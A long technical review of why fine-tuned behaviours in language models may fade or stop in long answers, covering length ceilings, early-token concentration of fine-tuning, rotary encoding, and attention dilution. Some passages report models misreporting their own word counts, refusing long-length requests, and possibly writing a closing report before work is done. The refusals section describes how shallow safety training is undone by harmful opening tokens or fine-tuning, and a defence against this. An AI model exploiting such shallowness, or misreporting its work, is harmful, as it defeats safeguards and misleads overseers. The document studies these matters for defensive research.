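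In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues had already blocked the end-of-sequence token in other tasks, and had also trained models that never saw it. One task used SCAN, a data set that turns commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. The models trained on outputs of up to 22 actions and then had to write longer ones. When a model could not stop by itself, the researchers ended its output at the correct length.

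| Share of longer outputs fully correct | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the token, free to stop | 16% | 0% |
| Trained with the token, blocked in testing | 18% | 53% |
| Trained without the token | 61% | 58% |

An LSTM is an older type of network that carries a running summary from one token to the next. Blocking the stop token barely helped it, so learning to stop had damaged its later output as well. The Transformer recovered nearly everything at this training length, but not at some others. After training on up to 28 actions, for example, it scored 57 per cent with the token blocked and 85 per cent if it had never learnt it.

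Newman and colleagues looked for the reason in the LSTMs' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each position. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the states of networks trained with the end-of-sequence token spread out by position in the sequence, a pattern the researchers call a length manifold. In sequences ten times longer than those in training, the states bunched at the ends of the pattern or left it, and the predictions got worse. In SCAN, once the end-of-sequence token became the most probable, the state stayed in the region associated with stopping, which they call a length attractor. A network that could not stop then repeated its last action or wrote irrelevant ones.

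In German–English translation, training without the token did not consistently help. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain other clues to length, which the models learn whether or not they see the token.

These findings complicate a test for fading in which one copy of a model is trained on short answers and another on long ones, and the two are compared with the end-of-sequence token blocked. At token 3,000, only the copy trained on short answers is past its usual stopping point. If it does worse there, the cause may be a general disturbance from being unable to stop, even if the trained behaviour would otherwise have lasted.

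### Shorter answers after training on short facts

Fine-tuning can also shorten the answers of a model that previously wrote at length. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-following models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on new facts. Each training set contained 9,600 questions from technical documents or biomedical articles, with answers of about 30 tokens. Before this training, the models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

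After fine-tuning on short answers about new facts, the median reply on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 190 words to 20. That is close to the length of the new training answers, although the requests had nothing to do with the new facts. Solutions to mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42, so the fine-tuning shortened answers sharply but did not cap them at the training length.

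Accuracy on IFEval fell by 45 percentage points on average, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changed by less than one point. The researchers scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The difference suggests that most of the damage was to the models' ability to write answers rather than to their knowledge.

Across 60 models fine-tuned with various methods, those that shortened their IFEval answers most tended to lose the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Missed word counts accounted for only a small part of this loss. Success on length requirements fell by 11 points, while success on requirements about structure or specific content fell by at least 55. For example, when asked for a letter in lower case, one model wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital.

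Fine-tuning may have changed length and instruction-following together, so the correlation doesn't prove that short answers caused the failures. The results also don't show that fine-tuned behaviours fade in longer answers, because the lost skills came from earlier training and few of the new answers were long enough to compare early positions with late ones.

In the remedy, InstructReplay, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once. During fine-tuning, a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the new model's next-token distribution close to the original's at every position in those saved answers. The average drop in score on five general benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. IFEval answers kept 85 per cent of their original length, and the models learnt the new facts roughly as well as they did without InstructReplay.

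Shi and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to the short factual answers. IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points, and answers shrank to 19 per cent of their original length. A penalty applied within 30-token answers has no term for later positions. This version also covered about a tenth as many positions, which may account for part of its weakness.

When the models replayed answers supplied with the instruction data set instead of their own, their mathematics solutions kept their original length, but accuracy on those problems still fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 under InstructReplay. The experiments covered small models and short training runs, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether InstructReplay preserves safety behaviour or performance on long texts.

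### Signals of remaining length

If the lengths seen in training influence when a model stops, its hidden states might contain an estimate of how much text is left. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for this estimate with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A linear probe does very little computation, so an accurate prediction means that the hidden state already contained the information in a simple form.

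On school mathematics problems, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted the length of each answer before the model began writing, with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. A second probe estimated the remaining tokens at each position in the answer, with an average error of 37. Counting down from the first estimate gave an error of 44, and guessing the median at every position gave 70. The hidden states therefore reflected some revision of the estimate during the answer.

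In a separate experiment, Merzouk and colleagues examined 55 places where Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at these places and fell by less than one token at comparable places elsewhere. They acknowledge that the probe may simply respond to the word "Wait".

They also tested whether changing the signal would change the length, by pushing the hidden state in one layer of Llama along the direction the probe had found. Answers averaged between 155 and 283 tokens depending on the push, compared with 227 without it. Merzouk and colleagues point out that this shows the direction can control length, but that a model left alone may never use it. They did not try pushing in random directions, so other directions might work as well.

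The study also excluded every answer that had not ended by 1,024 tokens, and these long answers matter most for a ceiling on length. The exclusion removed over 30 per cent of Llama's answers to one set of long reasoning problems. The study didn't test base models either, so it can't show whether fine-tuning creates the signal. If models do use the signal and learn it partly from short fine-tuning answers, it could help cause a ceiling, because in those answers it would seldom have indicated that thousands of tokens remained.

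### Missed targets in LIFEBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, measured how well 26 models hit requested lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese. When a request specified an exact length, an answer that fell short by a fraction $d$ of the target scored

$$100\,e^{-5d}$$

A single answer scores 61 if it is 10 per cent short, 40 if it is 18 per cent short, and 8 if it is half the requested length. At targets of 4,096 and above, no model consistently scored more than 40, but a low score can reflect a moderate miss as well as a very short answer.

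A second test asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly as many as a model's token limit allowed. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their outputs. Most of the others stopped far below their vendors' advertised limits, so those limits had not cut them off.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to count the words in their own answers. When the target was long, the models tended to write fewer words than requested and report more than they had written. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number regardless of how many words it had written. So even if hidden states contain an estimate of the remaining length, models may be unable to turn that estimate into an accurate count.

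The lengths of fine-tuning responses don't explain every answer that misses its target length. At the longest target, models refused the request or used other shortcuts, such as ending early, in more than 10 per cent of answers on average. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, which suggests that pretraining contributes.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *LARFT* (2026) uses only the benchmark's targets under 4,000 words, because its base models cannot write enough for the longer ones, and *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a version that measures length in tokens. Nobody appears to have published LIFEBench scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they miss long targets as badly.

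### What a ceiling can hide

When answers stop near the lengths seen in training, a test can miss fading because few answers are long enough to show it. With a stopping probability of 0.002 per token, only about four answers in a test of 200 prompts would reach token 2,000. Suppose the rate of a trained format has dropped from 95 to 60 per cent by that point. If the experimenter scores one passage there from each of the four answers, at least three will still show the format nearly half the time, so the test may well miss the drop.

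A developer who later gets the model to write longer answers, by training it on long responses or blocking the end-of-sequence token, would see many passages from late in an answer for the first time. They could blame the change for any weakness in those passages, even if the model had it all along.

Still, a ceiling on answer length is poor evidence that other behaviours fade. Stopping is tied to length in the training data, because every answer ends once and none exceeds the maximum length. But a marker used in every paragraph occurs at positions 50, 200 and 350, so the data gives the model no reason to drop it after position 400. A model could therefore learn from the same answers to stop at a length seen in training and to use the marker for as long as it writes.

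The ability to write long answers doesn't guarantee other behaviours. LongWriter can produce thousands of words, but it failed the constrained-section tasks set by He and colleagues at every length, even in documents of a few sections, so fading can't have been the cause.

The habit of ending with a report is harder to separate from stopping, because the model learns both from the ends of the same answers. Zavoral and colleagues' models moved on to the filler at a length familiar from training, before they had finished the result. A model trained to end with a report might likewise begin it after 400 tokens, with half the task still to do. Every answer that ended would then contain a report, so counting reports would not reveal the incomplete work.

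## Why fine-tuning changes early tokens more than late ones

Even if a developer gets a model past its length ceiling, the model's other trained behaviours may not last. Whether they do depends partly on where in an answer fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. Several research groups have compared fine-tuned models with their base models token by token, and most found the largest differences in the first few tokens. If fine-tuning barely changes the predictions for later tokens, a trained behaviour that appears late in an answer must depend largely on the base model's tendency to continue what it has already written.

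The argument has four steps:

1. Once an answer has opened in the trained way, the base model already predicts much of what follows.
2. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce small gradients, so they teach it little.
3. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's predictions mainly at the start of an answer.
4. Late in an answer, the trained behaviour depends on the opening and on the base model's ability to carry on from it.

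These steps lead to fading only if the base model sometimes fails to continue the behaviour, but even a low failure rate adds up over a long answer. Suppose the base model, given an answer that has kept to a format so far, keeps to it for one more paragraph 98 per cent of the time and never returns to it after a lapse. The format then lasts for five paragraphs in 90 per cent of answers, but for fifty in only 36 per cent. A developer who trained and tested on five-paragraph answers might not notice the problem.

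### How much each token teaches

Before the softmax, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Supervised fine-tuning raises the logit $z_y$ of the token $y$ that comes next in the training answer, and the gradient on it is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - P(y)$$

Suppose a training answer begins with "Certainly", and the base model gives that word a probability of 5 per cent, so the gradient is 0.95. Fifty tokens later, the answer is following a familiar pattern and the model gives the next token a probability of 95 per cent, so the gradient is 0.05, a nineteenth of the first.

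But an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. If 99 later tokens each have a gradient of 0.05, they add up to 4.95, about five times the gradient of the first token. Much of this can cancel out across training examples. Over many answers that begin with the same text, the average gradient on a token's logit equals the share of those answers that use the token next, minus the probability the model gives it. If 30 per cent of the answers continue with "However" and the model gives "However" a probability of 30 per cent, the average gradient is zero, even though the model's prediction was uncertain each time. Later tokens therefore change the model little when the base model's probabilities match the training answers. If they match poorly late in an answer, the gradients there can be as large as at the start.

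The model uses the same weights at every position, so fine-tuning can change late predictions even when late tokens produce small gradients. But confident predictions are harder to change. Raising a token's logit by 1 lifts its probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 95 to only 98 per cent.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this reasoning into a proof. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a base model's tendency to continue an answer along the lines it has already taken. In the formal version, the model gives every token of a training answer beyond some position a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. They show that, at those positions, the gradient of the model's probabilities with respect to its weights $\theta$ is limited:

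$$\|\nabla_\theta P\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the bound is $0.32C$, and with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ it is $0.1C$. They argue that early tokens therefore dominate the gradient in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

A further theorem extends the result to a whole training run, but it assumes bounded gradients and small steps. Runs with more steps must use smaller ones, so the total distance the weights can move stays below a fixed limit. The theorem therefore covers only modest fine-tuning and doesn't show that long training would leave late tokens unchanged.

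Lyu and colleagues also measured the probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then settled around 0.5 rather than near 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and take the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

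The difference matters for the worked example. At a probability of 0.5 the gradient is 0.5, about half the opening token's gradient rather than a nineteenth of it. The bound also becomes useless, because with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it allows more change than a softmax can produce. The argument can still hold if the model is unsure only because the training answers vary in wording, since the gradients from the different wordings would cancel. We can't tell from the measured probabilities whether that is the reason.

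### Token shifts in chat models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked how highly a base model ranked each token in a fine-tuned chat model's answers, given the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were unshifted, and 92.2 per cent were either unshifted or marginal. In a comparison of three pairs of models, shifted tokens were similarly rare, at 5 to 7 per cent.

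The differences between the two models shrank as the answers went on. The KL divergence fell, and the base model gave more and more probability to the chat model's chosen token, in places almost 1 by the end. From about the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

These results support the first and third steps of the argument, but only for text in the chat model's own style. The base model predicted each token from the chat model's preceding text, so its own errors never entered the context. If it generated 3,000 tokens on its own, it might drift away from a style that it predicts well one token at a time.

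The averages can also hide changes late in an answer. Shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". One was the first fragment of "Remember", which began a reminder at the end of the answer. Suppose each of 1,000 answers contains one such reminder, starting somewhere between positions 200 and 400, and the KL divergence is 3 at its first token. Only about five reminders start at any given position, so they add 0.015 to the average there. A plot of the average would look almost flat, although fine-tuning had changed how every answer ended.

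Lin and colleagues also prompted base models with a short set of instructions and three example answers, and the results matched or beat those of some chat models. The base models could therefore write in an assistant's style. But the examples showed complete answers, from a friendly opening to a closing summary, so the experiment doesn't show that an opening alone would lead a base model to write the ending.

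### Refusals and their opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models would continue a refusal that had been started for them. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the fine-tuned version, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. Safety training could therefore achieve much of its effect by making such openings likely, because the base model already tends to continue them harmlessly.

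Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models on a fixed set of harmful answers and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they separately fine-tuned the chat model on answers that conflicted with its refusals, the loss and gradients were also largest at the first few positions.

They attribute the low divergence at later tokens to missing training data. People rarely write a training answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces such an answer. Training therefore included almost none of the tokens needed to teach a late refusal. The argument about small gradients instead concerns tokens that were present but easy to predict. Positions beyond the length band also lack training data.

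To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to give the refusal directly after the request. Otherwise, they put a random number of tokens, from 1 to 100, from the start of the harmful answer before the refusal, and counted only the refusal in the loss. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and the chat model's original replies to preserve its general usefulness.

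After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers, and the model was far better at returning to a refusal. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The change at later tokens suggests that a token's predictability matters more than its position. The model assigns a low probability to a refusal 80 tokens into a harmful answer, so training on one gives a large gradient and can change the model's behaviour there. But the refusals began at most about 100 tokens into the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also return to a refusal after 3,000.

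Another of their experiments restricted changes to the opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks, but multiplied each token's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (P_{\text{new}} / P_{\text{old}})^{\beta_t}}$$

They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, its factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 at later positions.

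| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Score on dialogue summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Score on database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 25.5% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the refusals, as the argument predicts. But the model still learnt to write summaries and database queries almost as well as it did without the restriction. It must have learnt most of this after the fifth token, or through changes to the first five that were small enough for the restriction to allow. The third step of the argument therefore holds much better for refusals than for fine-tuning in general.

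### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length can differ from ordinary models throughout an answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers gave its answers to models of 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often the small model's first choice differed from the token in the answer. When the small model was an ordinary base or instruction-tuned model, the rate of disagreement dropped to about 20 per cent after the opening, then rose back to about 30 per cent and stayed there. Disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and a base model fell and stayed low, which is consistent with the pattern Lin and colleagues found.

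The disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The disagreement rate fell from about 40 per cent at the start of a sentence to about 15 per cent a few tokens later. At the start of each sentence, the reasoning model in effect selected whether to check, doubt or move on, and the ordinary models often did not predict which it would do.

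The large difference in size alone is unlikely to explain why the small models predict the large one less well. A small reasoning model, also with 1.5 billion parameters but trained similarly to the large one, agreed with it closely from start to finish.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found a change more concentrated in the first tokens when it compared the base versions of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The KL divergence between the two versions of each model peaked in the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Training had made certain openings much more likely. In Olmo, for example, the probability of starting with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", rose from 0.14 to 0.65.

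Starting the base Olmo model's answers with those two tokens raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after reinforcement learning. These answers averaged about 6,700 tokens, so a base model can keep working in a particular way long after a short opening. Longer answers did not explain the gain, because some other openings produced about twice as much text but scored lower than using no set opening.

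The opening worked because of an association from earlier training. "Okay" began 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data used late in Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. Opening with "Chicken" then gave an accuracy of 37.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent without the edit. They found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. The first step of the argument thus depends on the base model's training data. That data wouldn't include a reporting format that a company invented last month, so the base model may continue it less reliably.

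Li and colleagues may have found differences in late tokens, where Wang and colleagues found few, because the experiments used different measures and models. One counted disagreements between models of different sizes, and the other compared full probability distributions within a single model. Olmo's base model had already been trained on many reasoning examples, so reinforcement learning may also have changed its answers less after the opening.

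### How the opening keeps its influence

The opening of an answer could affect later text in two ways. It might act indirectly, with each sentence shaping the next, or the model might keep attending to the opening when it writes the later text.

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the first token of a partly written solution. Their three models, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, reason longer when they begin with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". The researchers took the first 200 tokens of long solutions to school mathematics problems, replaced the first token with "To" or "First", and let the model continue.

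| Average reasoning still to come, in tokens | Original first token | "To" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most, so the change had not simply broken the reasoning. The first token still had a direct effect after 199 tokens of identical text. The effect was much smaller on programming problems, where the remaining reasoning was only 5 to 13 per cent shorter.

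The first token affected the model's predictions mainly at a few positions. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total effect. These positions were more common early in the solution but also occurred late. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between solutions beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96 per cent. Blocking this attention at every third position had less effect, even though it covered more positions.

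A model's late text can therefore depend directly on the opening, through attention to a token hundreds of positions back. If that attention weakened as the answer grew, a behaviour could fade even while the recent text still looked right. But this experiment concerns how long a model reasons, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a fine-tuned format or tone.

Adding a cue later in an answer is much less effective than starting with it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's solutions. Accuracy was 69 to 71 per cent when the word was inserted at the first or second paragraph, but only 23 to 30 per cent at the third to sixth, below the 38 per cent that the model scored without any cue. Wherever they inserted the word, the model's hidden states at first moved closer to those for reasoning examples in its training data. This change lasted for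 at least 128 tokens after an early insertion but soon disappeared after a later one.

So a cue still affects late positions, but the text already written can outweigh it. This is a problem for any trained behaviour that has to start late in an answer. Even if fine-tuning makes the right word likely at token 3,000 and the model writes it, the rest of the behaviour might not follow.

### Adapters that act only on the prompt

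If fine-tuning needs to change late predictions directly, switching off the fine-tuned weights during the answer should make the model lose the behaviour as it writes. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests this by applying an adapter while the model reads the prompt and removing it before the first token of the answer. The fine-tuning can then affect the answer only through attention to the keys and values stored for the prompt.

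The researchers expected the prompt-only adapter's influence to weaken with distance from the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on the LongWriter data and requested texts in four length ranges, from a few hundred words to tens of thousands. With LoRA, the prompt-only adapter did as well as an ordinary adapter in every range, in matching the requested length and in overall quality, with no sign of the expected decline.

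A second kind of adapter, DiReFT, failed when the researchers applied it only to the prompt. DiReFT edits the hidden states between layers instead of correcting weight matrices. For most requests for 2,000 words or more, the model wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. It still tended to write at length but could no longer adjust the length to the request. The researchers did not establish why the two adapters behaved differently.

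Adapters applied only to the prompt did worse on some other measures. In supervised fine-tuning, they had a higher loss on new examples, although their scores on practical tasks were not significantly different. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, they scored 2.04 percentage points lower on average, a small but statistically significant difference ($p = 0.014$). Applying the adapter during the answer as well evidently helps, even if long-form writing doesn't require it.

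The LoRA result is a serious objection to the claim that behaviours fade because fine-tuning changes late tokens only slightly. A behaviour lasted for thousands of tokens even though the model generated them all with weights that fine-tuning had not changed. But the training answers were long, so the test mostly covered lengths seen in training. A score for length or general quality could also stay high while a repeated phrase or citation format disappeared. Fine-tuning the same adapters on 300-token answers with a marker in every paragraph would test the claim more directly.

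### Which behaviours depend on the opening

The early-token argument works best for behaviours that the opening establishes and ordinary text tends to sustain, such as writing in French, using a formal tone, or refusing. Base models are trained on many documents that continue as they began, so fine-tuning has little to add after the first sentence. Such a behaviour could last well beyond the length of the training responses, but fine-tuning hasn't separately trained the model to maintain it if the text starts to drift.

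Some markers, such as McMillan's code comments, must appear many times in an answer. A base model would be unlikely to predict the first comment, but after several it could continue the pattern by copying. Fine-tuning would then teach the model most about the first few comments and little about later ones. Late in an answer, the behaviour might depend on copying an unbroken run of earlier comments, so a few omissions could start its decline.

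An experimenter could measure this dependence by having the base model continue the first part of a fine-tuned model's answer. If the base model keeps using the marker as often as the fine-tuned model does, the behaviour relies on the text already there. If only the fine-tuned model keeps using it, training must have changed later predictions too. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on Olmo, and the base model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued from an opening the trained model had written. However, they scored final answers rather than measuring a behaviour at successive positions.

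The argument does not cover behaviours that need a fresh decision late in the answer, such as writing a closing report or keeping to a refusal at the end of a long chain of reasoning, where some reasoning models falter. It is hard to predict from the opening of an answer whether a report will follow, and a base model may give the report's first words a low probability. Those words would then produce a large gradient during fine-tuning, even though they come late. The model can learn the report well from short answers, as Llama-2-7B-Chat evidently learnt its closing "Remember". But it may begin the report at a length familiar from training, before a longer task is finished.

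## How position and attention shift in longer answers

Fine-tuned weights are the same at every token, but their inputs change as an answer grows. By token 3,000, the prompt is thousands of tokens back, and attention is divided among thousands of tokens instead of a few hundred. Either change could weaken a trained behaviour. Fine-tuning on short answers never exercised the new weights at such distances, and attention to any one relevant token thins out as text accumulates, even at distances the model was trained on. *Jet-Long* (2026), which proposes a way to extend context windows, lists the two as separate failures with separate remedies. Developers can rescale the rotations of rotary encoding for unfamiliar distances and sharpen the softmax for thinning attention.

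Most of the evidence comes from retrieval, arithmetic and prompted instructions, so it bears on fine-tuned behaviours only indirectly.

### Adapters at unfamiliar distances

Under rotary encoding, the attention score between two tokens is a sum of waves. In a form equivalent to the one that Wu, Du and Peng (2026) use in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, the score at a distance of $m$ tokens is

$$S(m) = \sum_n r_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \phi_n)$$

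The content of the two tokens sets the strength $r_n$ and starting angle $\phi_n$ of each wave. The distance between them changes only the angle, at a fixed rate $\omega_n$.

An adapter on the query or key matrices changes the waves' strengths and starting angles, so its effect on the score is also a sum of waves. Training on short answers with short prompts shapes that sum at distances up to a few hundred tokens. The adapter's effect at longer distances depends on which waves the training happened to change.

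Suppose an adapter makes the model attend more to a key word in the prompt by adding a wave of strength 2 with a speed of 0.001 radians per token. At a distance of 300 tokens, it adds $2\cos(0.3) = 1.91$ to the attention score, which multiplies the word's weight before normalisation by 6.8. At 3,000 tokens, it adds $2\cos(3) = -1.98$, which cuts that weight to about a seventh, so the adapter suppresses the word it was meant to emphasise. If training had instead used the slowest wave, with a base of 10,000, the adapter would have added 2.00 at 300 tokens and 1.88 at 3,000. The two adapters look almost the same on 300-token answers.

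Wu and colleagues did not study adapters, so this extension of their formula is an inference. They examined how distance alone can reverse which of two tokens scores higher. In their illustration, a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" at short distances but below it at longer ones. Fast waves help a model distinguish neighbouring positions, but they also make these rankings less stable over long distances. Rescaling the fast waves, without any training, raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by up to 25 percentage points. This was the best result among many task settings, and the typical gain was smaller.

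*Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) also found that the waves differ in how far they can usefully reach. When it varied the largest distance for one group of dimensions at a time, the distance that gave the best retrieval differed between groups. A real adapter spreads its changes over many dimensions and layers, so some of its effect would probably survive at long range while the rest stopped working as intended.

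The problem mainly affects behaviours that depend on the prompt. Long prompts in training can prepare an adapter for long distances between the prompt and the text being generated. If the training examples put 5,000-token documents before 300-token answers, training already covers distances of 5,000 tokens. Randomising positions during training could cover long distances without long text.

### Parity and other length tests

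In an early test of fine-tuning on short problems, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, a task called parity. They trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits (their appendix says 3 to 20) and tested on strings of 3 to 40. The models did well at the lengths they were trained on and badly at longer ones, and the largest model did little better than the smallest, despite being about 260 times its size.

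Models can fail outside their training range even when every position is familiar. In one variant of the experiment, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and changed only the number of ones, training on 10 to 20 ones and testing on 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100 per cent inside the training range and about as good as guessing outside it. The researchers conclude that the models counted the ones all at once instead of updating the answer bit by bit, so what they learnt for one count did not carry over to another.

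They also fine-tuned models to write out the running answer, one step per bit. Adding padding to keep the relevant bit at a familiar distance improved performance, but large errors remained. Without the padding, longer inputs caused errors even in the first few steps, before the written solution had grown long. So prompt length can cause errors independently of position in the answer. This result is only an analogy for fading, because LaMDA handles distance with learned adjustments to the attention scores instead of rotations, and parity is a skill rather than a format or tone.

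Later work shows that how a model encodes position strongly affects its performance beyond the training length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes small models that store a separate vector for each absolute position. After training on lengths up to 16, the vectors for positions beyond 16 had kept their initial values or, under weight decay, shrunk to nothing. Accuracy at those lengths stayed near chance. Rotary models have no such untrained vectors, because a fixed rule gives the rotation at every distance.

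### Overfitting to the training length

Anil and colleagues noticed that models with almost the same loss on familiar lengths could perform very differently on longer ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate. The amount of training also matters. The first clear evidence of this came from recurrent models, which compress all earlier input into a fixed-size state.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, trained Mamba-2, a recurrent architecture, on sequences of 1,024 tokens. An 85-million-parameter version predicted text well beyond that length until it had trained on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. After that, its predictions got worse past the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that long training fits a model too closely to the states that arise early in a text,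 and that longer texts produce states that did not occur in training.

In a separate experiment, each training sequence started from the final state of another sequence. After about 500 steps of this, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. The models that failed had relied too heavily on the first tokens of the text, even when those were far away, which is the opposite of a prompt losing its influence.

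In October 2026, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues reported the same decline in Transformers in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*. They trained 400-million-parameter models on 2,000-token sequences and tested them on longer ones during training. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, performance on longer text peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and was 55 per cent higher on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, but the score later dropped to almost half.

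Dropout reduced the decline. It sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero during training, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. The usual implementation applies dropout just before a normalisation step. Dropout makes the numbers vary more, so normalisation shrinks them more in training than in use, when dropout is off. For example, if a layer's output supplies half of the signal's mean square and dropout zeroes 30 per cent of that output, the average input to the next layer is about 9 per cent smaller in training. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this difference.

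Vasylenko and colleagues tested both versions by training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, for another billion tokens on sequences of 4,000.

| Further training of SmolLM3 | Finding one hidden item in 8,000 tokens | The same in 256,000 tokens | RULER at 4,000 tokens | RULER at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no dropout | 0% | 0% | 83.5 | 1.1 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2% | 0% | 76.1 | 22.5 |
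| Dropout after normalisation | 100% | 100% | 74.1 | 50.6 |

The gain on long text came with a loss of about nine points at the training length. The loss was about six points with a variant of dropout that also corrects the spread of the numbers.

In these models, the layers with rotary encoding attended only to the latest 4,000 tokens, and the remaining layers used no position encoding. The rotary layers therefore never processed a new distance, yet without dropout the model failed completely at 8,000 tokens. Something other than unseen rotations must have caused that failure.

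All of this concerns pretraining or continued pretraining. If fine-tuning works the same way, many passes over short answers could produce a model that shows a behaviour perfectly at 400 tokens but poorly at 4,000, and developers who tested only short answers would miss the problem. Developers often save copies of a model during fine-tuning, so they could check for this by scoring long answers from an early copy and a late one.

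### Attention dilution

The size of attention dilution follows from the softmax formula given earlier. Suppose one relevant token has a score $\Delta$ higher than each of $n$ competing tokens. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the competitors' common factor gives its weight:

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With an advantage of 6, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 403. The token receives 45 per cent of the weight against 500 competitors and 7 per cent against 5,000. Once $n$ is much larger than 403, doubling the text roughly halves the weight. Keeping 45 per cent against 5,000 competitors would require an advantage of 8.3, because having ten times as many competitors raises the required advantage by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

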